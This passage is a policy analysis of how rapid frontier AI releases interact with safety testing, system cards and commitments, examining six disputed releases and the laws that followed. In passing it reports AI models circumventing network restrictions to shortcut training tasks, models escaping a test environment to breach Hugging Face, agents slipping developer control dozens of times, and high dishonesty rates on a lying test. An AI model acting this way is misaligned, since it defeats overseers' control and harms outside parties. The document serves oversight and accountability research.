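Frequent releases give staff less experience with each model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it acknowledged that its evidence on the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. It did not think this significantly changed its conclusions. This comes closest of the evidence here to showing a direct effect of pace, but the effect is small, and Mythos 5 had already been in use for some time.

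There is less evidence about rushed reports. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Within three weeks, it had corrected the card's health scores, because it had configured the tests wrongly, and revised parts of the alignment section. Hurry may have caused the mistakes, but whether a developer publishes corrections also depends on whether it rechecks its cards.

Outside readers also run short of time. The blogger Zvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he skimmed parts of a 319-page card because he had recently read three very similar ones. If others do the same, a faster pace could make lapses both more common and harder to notice.

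### Faster, earlier and reused tests

Developers can argue that they no longer need months for testing because they have automated much of the work, can test a model during training, and can reuse results when a new model closely resembles an old one.

Automation saves time on risks that testers already understand. For Astra, OpenAI used AI attackers to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and it retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It also simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. A company can repeat such tests on every release in little extra time, but they become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for Astra because recent models scored close to the maximum, and somebody had to design replacements. A longer testing period is most useful for finding problems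 that no existing test covers.

Testing a model during training shortens the wait before launch. Anthropic's automated reviewers examined several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its tasks. But early results may not hold for the finished model. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a substantial gap in ability between the early Mythos Preview that UK AISI first tested and the final version. A developer that relies on early tests therefore has to repeat some of them at the end so that its system card describes the version it releases.

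Charnock and colleagues note that even a 20-day window has this problem if training continues during it. A shorter test on the final version can be more informative than a longer one on a version the developer has since changed.

METR reused its evaluation of GPT-5 when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to create the risks it was studying, so it had to establish that the new model was incremental. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and OpenAI gave assurances about how it had trained the model. METR did not verify those assurances independently.

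METR also projected the trend six months ahead and estimated a worst-case time horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It judged that even 20 hours would not be enough for a model to pose the catastrophic risks in question. An assessment like this can cover several releases, so the amount of testing need not grow with the number of models. But this depends on gradual progress and working measurements. By June 2026, METR could not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270.

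These replies are convincing for small updates with familiar risks. They are weaker when a model is much more capable than its predecessor, or when the developer has changed how the model is trained or used.

### Testing before the release stage

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks the debate about testing windows is wrong to focus on external release. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. In his view, a capable model with bad aims could do damage earlier, during training or the developer's own tests.

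In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and, with no person directing them, breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A later public launch could not have prevented the breach, because it happened during testing.

Hobbhahn's argument predates the breach. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argued that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. METR also said in 2025 that developers should ideally evaluate such risks before or during training. In September 2026 Apollo Research called for "embedded" evaluators with the same access as employees, because tests on the final version come too late. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the work, but METR reached much the same view of the timing while refusing payment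 from developers.

Developers have begun to add checks at this earlier stage. Anthropic said it would repeat its 24-hour check for future models. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely as coding agents, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes from Anthropic's experience that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that control should depend more on staged access and continuous monitoring.

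Some safety commitments apply before release. OpenAI's framework requires protections against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when the company uses a "High" capability model heavily for internal research. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts doubt whether OpenAI had properly put those protections in place before the breach. If they are right, the lapse had no direct connection with a launch date.

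For such lapses, release cadence is a poor measure of pressure. The pressure depends on how often a company starts using a new snapshot, or fixed version of a model, for its own work, and outsiders have no list of those snapshots. Release timing does matter for deliberate misuse, because a stranger who wants help with a biological weapon generally has to wait until the developer gives outsiders access. For that risk, the weeks before release are still the last chance to find out what the model can do.

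## How firms decide that a release falls outside a commitment

If a safety commitment does not cover a release, the developer can skip the tests or the report without breaking the commitment. Developers that release models frequently often have to decide whether a commitment applies. Most of the Gemini models that Google released in the year to November 2026 were not new top models, and Google had to decide what it owed the public for each of them. Developers make these decisions themselves, and outsiders usually learn of them when an expected report doesn't appear.

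Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI made six disputed decisions that a release fell outside a commitment. Their reasons differed, and critics have a stronger case against some of the decisions than others.

### Previews: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, and said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google had already promised three times to report on models like this one. The first promise was in the July 2023 White House commitments, and Google's benchmark claim brought the model within their scope. The second was in a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, in which companies agreed to report publicly on their systems' abilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The third was in the Seoul commitments of May 2024.

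On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that none had appeared a week later. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. At that point, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported, Google still called the model a "preview" and limited what some users could do with it, but was offering it widely to American college students. The company said it would publish a fuller report with the final version, "once per model family", and called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The longer report appeared in late June.

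Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, noticed that the card lacked important results, such as those from red-teaming. He said Google might have released its strongest model before it finished testing, or it might have finished testing but withheld the results until the model was available to every user. The first would be much more serious. Google's statement in April contradicts it, but nobody could confirm that statement from the six-page card.

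Google was also slow to explain who outside the company had tested the model. In April it did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had received it. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its testers and say when they had access. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). It also told Time magazine that UK AISI had received the model only after 25 March. Both statements can be true, but most people who saw only the first would assume that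 the institute had tested the model before launch.

The preview label is a weak defence, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text exempts previews and the public was already using the model. Google's stronger argument is that the White House text sets no deadline. Giving UK AISI late access broke no promise. But there is a strong case that Google lapsed in what it disclosed about testing, because the Seoul commitments do not let a company stay silent about outside testers, and Google apparently took about five months to say whether a government institute had been involved.

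### Below the frontier: GPT-4.1

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would publish no safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI published a safety report for two of these models, o3 and o4-mini, in the same month.

OpenAI's reading fits the July 2023 White House wording, which covers only models beyond the "current" industry frontier. If "current" meant current in July 2023, the promise would cover GPT-4.1, which surpassed the models of that time. It would also now cover nearly every small model on the market, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant for the frontier. The September 2023 wording would not have covered GPT-4.1 either, since OpenAI already had stronger models.

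Kahn and Nolan raise a different objection, more about safety than wording. OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would have withheld it. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the new model might have reached that level, and without a report outsiders could not tell whether it had.

The case that OpenAI broke a commitment is weak, but it exposes a flaw in the commitment. If a developer has to report only on models more capable than its best existing one, it can release any number of cheaper models that fall short of its best without reporting on them, even if each is more capable than anything on sale a year earlier. The cheaper models may well have more users. Safety frameworks avoid this problem when they use fixed thresholds, because a model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon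 is equally dangerous whether or not its maker also sells a better one.

### Products launched before their reports: Deep Research

In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports to answer users' questions. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published the system card weeks later, and they cite no explanation from the company.

A company could argue that its commitments cover models and that a tool like Deep Research is a product. That argument would have been awkward for OpenAI, which treated Deep Research as needing a system card by publishing one, so only the timing was left to dispute. The card was late by any ordinary standard, and Bankston named this kind of delay as a failure to keep safety reporting in step with releases. But the White House text gave no date, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is much less clear whether OpenAI broke the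 promise as written.

California's newer rule, that a report must appear no later than the deployment, removes this defence for the models it covers.

### The same underlying model: the Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, Gemini's extended reasoning mode. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google commits in its safety framework to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

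The group received two answers, described in Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the previous model's evaluations.

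The inference is plausible, and DeepLearning.AI also attributed an improvement in Deep Think to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the two scores don't prove it, because the 31.1% is from Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous version of Deep Think. Longer reasoning alone can raise a score considerably, as it did for the first Deep Think in 2025.

The commitment applies whichever model was underneath. Google promised to evaluate again after a material increase in performance, and a change to the mode could produce one as easily as a new base model could. Its first answer therefore doesn't show that the update fell outside the commitment. Its second is better, because if Google did run additional evaluations, it kept the promise to evaluate. But it gave outsiders nothing to check when it launched the update. The evidence of poor disclosure is fairly strong, though it rests on a campaign group's account, and it remains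 unproven that Google left the model untested.

### Built for another purpose: Grok Code Fast 1

xAI set itself a numerical limit, which should have left less room for interpretation. In the safety framework it published in August 2025, it said it would accept the risk of deploying a model if the model's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The test puts a question to a model neutrally and then again under pressure to lie. In one example the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes, after saying no to the neutral question, has lied.

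About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote that this raised no serious concerns for the time being because the model was "intended for agentic coding applications" and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was worse than Grok 4 at tasks that could help someone make weapons or attack computers.

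Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, replied in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that the limit had no exception for a model's purpose or abilities. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with a coding agent, which can act as well as talk. xAI's own card also weakens its defence. In it, the company said it ran most of its usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. It also ran MASK without the software that lets the model work as a coding agent, so it had no honesty score for the use on which its defence relied.

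xAI could have argued instead that the limit was a bad one. Stein-Perlman thinks it was. He considers 50% far too lenient, and he doubts that a model's willingness to lie on instruction reveals much about whether it would pursue aims of its own. xAI suggested that its safety training might have raised the score, because it had taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. But the company kept the limit. The framework that xAI (2025) wrote in December to comply with California's law has the same threshold, again with no exception for coding models.

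In The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), Stein-Perlman said that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". "Quietly" is only partly fair, since xAI published both the limit and the score, though it did not point out that the score exceeded the limit. This is still the clearest lapse of the six, because xAI chose the limit, ran the test, got a result well over the limit and released the model anyway.

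Later xAI models have passed narrowly. Gallagher gives a score of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists 47% for Grok 4 Fast when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. A developer that sells both settings can pass or fail its own limit depending on which one it counts.

### A different reading of the wording: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI decided to take precautions.

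OpenAI put safeguards in place against hackers who might misuse GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute concerns a second set of safeguards that its framework also called for, against misbehaviour by the model itself during internal use. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The wording could give the impression that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed the second set. OpenAI said it had meant only models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that.

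The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken both its own framework and SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said that indirect tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

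Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it had little evidence that the model fell outside the rule. The company acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also reported that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had watched the model make new findings after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens of cybersecurity work. That observation makes it harder to justify confidence that the model wasn't autonomous in OpenAI's sense, though it doesn't settle the question.

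OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as having dangerous hacking abilities because it could not rule them out, but treated it as having no autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy reliably. The second assumption meant that OpenAI did not need a set of safeguards that it had not finished building. It had been monitoring its staff's use of the models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this could not prevent harm as adequate safeguards would.

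Critics have the better argument, because a developer that can wait until launch to explain what its rule meant can escape almost any rule. But no court or regulator has ruled on the question, so this is still an alleged lapse.

### What California has done since

In February 2026, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He was willing to discuss an investigation into xAI, whose chatbot had generated sexual images of people without their consent.

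In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and the state's public attention shifted to that attack. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Bonta announced a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

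California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of inadequate monitoring and safeguards and of obstructing the investigation, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The title page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and nuisance, and the case centres on the July attack, so the suit does not look like the test of SB 53 that observers expected in February. By early December, California had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

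The two disputes overlap. In February, OpenAI said it didn't need the safeguards meant for models that act against their developer's wishes inside the company. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves this, OpenAI's February reading will look more careless, although the court may never have to decide whether that reading was wrong.

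### Pace or vague wording

Gallagher concludes from the Midas Project's monitoring of AI companies that when a safety commitment conflicts with shipping a model, "the commitments seem to give way". She thinks this happens because a firm that slows down falls behind rivals that don't, and because each firm judges its own compliance.

Her best evidence of this pressure comes from Anthropic, which is not involved in any of the six cases. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. A model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, before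 a release could break it.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the pressure exists. It is less clear that pressure decided the six cases, because a watchdog looks for broken promises and has little reason to record kept ones. Firms sometimes choose the less convenient option when a case is doubtful. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it qualified, and Anthropic wrote a full system card for Claude Sonnet 5 although the model did not advance the company's frontier.

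Wanting to launch on time is also different from launching often, since a firm that released one model a year would still want to release it on schedule. Bankston argued in April 2025 that companies that fail to keep even their most basic reporting promises must be releasing models too quickly, but this follows only if a slower schedule would have produced the reports. For each case, the table gives the length of delay that would have avoided the dispute and the wording that would have settled it without a delay. The entries are estimates where the developer has not said how long the missing work would have taken.

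| Release | Delay that would have avoided the dispute | Wording that would have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three weeks for the short card, three months for the full report | A deadline for publication |
| GPT-4.1 | No delay would have helped, as OpenAI planned no report | A fixed level of ability that triggers a report |
| Deep Research | A few weeks | A deadline for publication |
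| Deep Think update | About a week | A duty to publish new evaluations as well as run them |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Long enough to retrain the model | None, as the limit was already a number |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Days to amend the framework, probably much longer to build the safeguards | A clear statement of whether autonomy was part of the trigger |

Release pace best explains the cases where a report was simply late. Google could have held the Deep Think update for a week and launched it alongside Gemini 3.1 Pro and its model card. That wait would have been short, but when models replace one another quickly, any delay takes up a larger share of the time before the next one. A three-week delay would have taken up a tenth of the gap between Google's flagships in 2023 and almost a quarter of the gap in early 2026. A faster schedule therefore gives a firm more reason to publish a report after the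 release, even if its staff take no longer to write it.

Release pace explains the Grok Code Fast 1 lapse least well. xAI had the score before the release, so it had enough time to test. It also released flagship models less often than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did in early 2026, yet its lapse was the clearest of the six. This is weak evidence because it is only one case.

The role of release pace is harder to judge for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to wait, since it believed the model had put it ahead in AI coding, according to *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026). Yet the company described its protections against hackers as the product of months of work, and testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one part of them, so OpenAI had time for safety work and spent it on the risk of misuse. The schedule still affected the testing. The testers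 worked with earlier models, the last of them GPT-5.2-Codex in January, and OpenAI had to assume that the results would hold for the new one. In its complaint over the July attack, California blames what it alleges is a culture at OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

A vaguely worded commitment can lead to lapses at any release pace, but it leads to more of them when a firm releases more models. Suppose one firm releases four flagships a year, one of which is a borderline case, and a second firm releases the same four plus nine smaller models, six of which are borderline. If critics have good grounds to reject half of each firm's decisions on borderline releases, the first firm has 0.5 lapses a year and the second has 3.5. The share of releases with a lapse also rises, from about 13% to 27%, although the second firm is just as honest and gives its testers as much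 time with each model. A higher lapse rate at a fast firm may therefore come from the kind of models it adds, even if it doesn't rush testing.

Clearer wording would have settled five of the six disputes, but it would not have stopped xAI, which had a clear rule and made an exception for itself. Gallagher concludes that companies should neither write the standards nor judge their own compliance. She points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also doubts that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter a company that investors value at $730 billion. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended the law's light touch, arguing that AI changes too quickly for legislators to set technical standards. That is a reason not to write detailed safety tests into law, but it is a weaker objection to a publication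 deadline or to having someone outside the company decide whether a preview counts as a release.

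## Safety reports adapted to frequent releases

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model's launch in March 2025. It released four Flash models between May and September 2026, and the date of each card in Google DeepMind's list matches the model's release date. The newer cards are probably quicker to write because Google refers readers to an earlier model's card for much of the information instead of repeating it.

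Developers now keep their safety documents up to date with releases in four ways. They publish addenda to earlier cards, apply one model's test results to another, put results on a website they can update, or report on all their models at fixed intervals. Each saves work by leaving out whatever the developer thinks has not changed.

### Addenda

An addendum is a short report on a new model version. It relies on an earlier system card for whatever it does not repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) appeared three months after the GPT-5 card. OpenAI retested the models on forbidden content, jailbreaks and harmful requests that included images. It also tested how they responded to users who showed signs of delusion, mania or growing emotional dependence on the chatbot.

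OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and that it also did worse on self-harm requests with images.

The safety report covers dangerous capabilities in one short paragraph. OpenAI treated the models as "High" for biology and chemistry, as it had with GPT-5, and kept the same safeguards. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it tested "near-final" versions and concluded that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High.

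Carrying over the High rating is the safer of these two steps. If a developer assumes the worst about the old model and applies the same assumption to the new one, the safeguards stay on and are inadequate only if the new model needs stronger ones. A finding of low risk is less safe to carry over, so OpenAI was right to run new tests, though the final version could still have differed from the one tested.

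GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 by 29 days. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the new model's safety measures as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. Readers who wanted the full account had to consult all three documents and work out which measures had changed.

By October 2026 OpenAI was publishing safety reports every week or two. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October, and another update to Luna followed on 29 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published between the two, covers a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Terra. It has new sections on jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and deception of users, among other subjects.

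OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra performs on a par with Astra on a benchmark of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. Similar ability is a reason to rely on Astra's card for Terra. But a lower price can raise the risk even at the same ability, because an attacker can afford ten times as many attempts.

Safety reports labeled "addendum" differ in how much testing they describe. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, includes eight tests of biological and chemical ability, one of them on how coronaviruses enter cells. The GPT-5.1 addendum included far less on the same risk.

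Addenda can also be late. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the change cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%, but it is dated 27 October, 24 days after people began using the new version.

### Inherited assessments

Google sometimes applies one model's results for severe risks to another model. Its safety framework sets critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Each level has an alert threshold set below it, meant to warn Google that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.

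A simple example is Live Translate, which turns speech in one language into speech in another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) reports on translation quality, delay and how natural the voice sounded. Google also had people check the final model against its content policies. For severe risks, it relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model. It judged Live Translate less capable than 3.1 Pro and therefore unlikely to reach any critical level.

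This reasoning is sound if the new model is weaker at everything relevant to the risk, which is likely for a translation tool. But it could miss a danger that comes from the new use, such as a fraudster holding a live conversation in a language they don't speak, though that kind of harm is probably too small to fall under Google's framework.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) used the same reasoning, calling the model less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. By May 2026 the argument had changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) said that the new model "excels at agents and coding" but had no material increase in ability in the areas that matter for severe risks. This argument is weaker because the new model may be better than the old one in some respects, and someone has to decide how much improvement is too much.

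Google has also narrowed its rule for when it must reassess a model. The previous version, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), required a new assessment if a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, requires one only if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The change came two months after the Deep Think dispute, in which critics relied on the older wording. Nothing shows that the dispute caused the change, but the same complaint would now be harder to make.

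To guard against gradual drift, the rule has Google compare a new version with the last model it assessed in full, which may not be the immediate predecessor. If a developer compared each version only with the one before it, it could dismiss each of four successive 8% gains as immaterial, even though they compound to 36%.

Inheritance saves a lot of work. Google released 13 general-purpose Gemini models in the year to 18 November 2026 and published full assessments of at least four (3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.7 Flash and 4 Argon). If a full assessment takes eight weeks, as in the earlier example, 13 would keep two teams busy all year, while four would take about 60% of one team's time. A firm can therefore release many more models without rushing its testers, provided the models it skips are similar to the ones it tested.

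### The chain behind Gemini 3.6 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) combines new results with references to earlier documents.

| Subject | New work on 3.6 Flash | What Google inherited |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Ten benchmark results | Nothing |
| Forbidden content | Automated comparison with 3.5 Flash, and red-teaming by Google staff | Policies and method, from the 3.5 Flash card, then 3 Flash, then 3 Pro |
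| Training data | None described | The same chain of three cards |
| Cyberattacks | Additional tests, which put the model below the critical level | Details, from the 3.1 Pro card |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A judgement that ability had not materially increased | Results for 3.1 Pro |
| Manipulation, AI research and misalignment | The same judgement | Results for 3.1 Pro |
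| Testing by outside groups | None described | Tests on an early version of 3 Pro, from November 2025 |

The most important step in Google's argument is its claim that 3.6 Flash was not materially more capable than 3.1 Pro in the risk areas. 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten benchmark results in its model card. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, it scored 63.9% against 42.6%. Google's claim covers only the areas in its framework, but one of those is a model's ability to speed up AI research, which is close to what MLE-Bench measures. Google may have had good evidence from other tests, but it did not publish the figures behind its judgement.

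Google's next release, Gemini 3.7 Flash, provides a partial check on this inference. Google assessed 3.7 Flash in full 23 days later. According to Google DeepMind's model card, it could do individual coding tasks but could not chain them into a research project, and it stayed below the alert threshold for AI research. Google built 3.7 Flash from 3.6 Flash, and the newer model scored higher on most benchmarks. 3.6 Flash was therefore probably below the threshold too, which supports the inference in the area where the benchmarks gave most reason to doubt it.

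The result for weapons was less reassuring. Some experts got accurate, usable information from 3.7 Flash for every stage of both scenarios that Google tested. The model reached the alert threshold. It stayed below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it towards some details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) had placed that earlier model below the alert threshold in February. Either the models crossed the threshold in those six months or Google's tests changed. The published cards don't show whether 3.6 Flash reached the threshold, and its card had no biology benchmark that might have helped readers estimate this.

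A model that inherits an earlier assessment can also be held to an outdated standard. In April 2026 Google introduced "tracked" capability levels, which cover significant risks that arise at lower levels of ability than the critical levels. The model cards for 3.5 Flash, Live Translate and 3.6 Flash do not mention the tracked levels, because those models inherited an assessment from February. Google reported results for the new levels in August, when it assessed 3.7 Flash.

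The outside testing is even older. In 2025, external groups tested "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google also ran its full set of weapons evaluations on an earlier version, then checked that the final version had not changed materially and did limited additional testing. A reader who relies on the outside results for 3.6 Flash must therefore assume that nothing important changed from that early version to 3 Pro, then to 3.1 Pro, and then to 3.6 Flash.

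Gemini 3.8 Flash was released on the weakest basis of all. In the 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, a "safety buffer" lets the company assume that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. But 3.7 Flash had already crossed the alert thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, so that assumption no longer applied to those risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies instead on the company's judgement that the new model was not materially more capable than 3.7 Flash. The company had reported additional cyber tests for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, but it reported none for 3.8 Flash. Google's framework permits this, so on the published evidence it is not a lapse, but it is a thin basis for releasing what was then Google's best publicly available model.

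Everyday content safety has less protection against gradual decline from one release to the next. When red-teamers looked for problems outside Google's strict policies, they compared each of the four 2026 Flash models with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google reported only that they found no egregious concerns. Google's automated tests compare each model only with its predecessor. On the multilingual automated test, 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash, which Google described as a slight regression. Google doesn't publish the underlying rates and warns that results are not directly comparable between model cards, so outsiders can't add up the changes to find out whether the newest model is safer than one from a year earlier.

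### Hubs and change logs

In May 2025 OpenAI published a web page with safety scores for several of its models, including results on jailbreaks and factual errors. System cards gave results at launch, and the page was meant to show how models performed later. OpenAI promised to update the page "periodically", a term so vague that the promise would be hard to break.

The company's later Deployment Safety Hub collects full cards, addenda and updates, each with a publication date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens with a change log. A log is useful because developers correct their cards, as OpenAI did with Astra's health scores. If a company overwrites a card without logging the change, readers cannot tell what it disclosed on the day of release.

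On 23 November 2026, Google's list of model cards had no entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon, although Neon had come out five days earlier and Google calls the list "comprehensive" in its cards. The list may have been out of date, or Google may have covered the models in another document. Readers could quickly find out which from a well-kept hub.

### Reports on a fixed schedule

Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover its models together. The policy it adopted in February 2026 sets an interval of three to six months between reports. At Anthropic's pace that year, about one model every three weeks, each report would span four to nine releases.

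Safety reports published on a schedule have two advantages over reports on single models. They can cover models that a company uses only internally, which have no public release to prompt a report. An example framework from METR (2025) also has a separate heading for reports on the risks of internal use. Scheduled reports also remove the temptation to classify a release as minor to avoid a report, because the report is due anyway.

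Its weakness is that a model released the day after a report could be in use for up to six months before the next one. Anthropic reduces this problem by continuing to publish system cards for individual models. It produces the risk reports in addition to these, so they are unlikely to save its staff much work.

### What the law requires at each release

California's SB 53 requires developers to report on each new frontier model, and each "substantially modified" version of an existing one, by the time they deploy it. A system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state, every three months or on another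 reasonable schedule.

The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. Google DeepMind does this with the two conditions described above, so Google itself judges both whether ability has materially increased and whether the increase matters. Critics could argue that a model with a new name and better scores is a new model, which needs a report whatever the framework says. Even then, the developer must summarise the assessments it carried out, so the summary could be very short if its framework allows it to inherit an assessment.

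The European Union's code of practice, which Google and OpenAI have both signed, requires developers to give regulators a report by the time they put a model on the market. If they are acting in good faith, they can submit an interim report then and take up to 15 more business days to complete the full one. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

The code offers relief for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The developer need not arrange outside evaluations or publish a summary of its report. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

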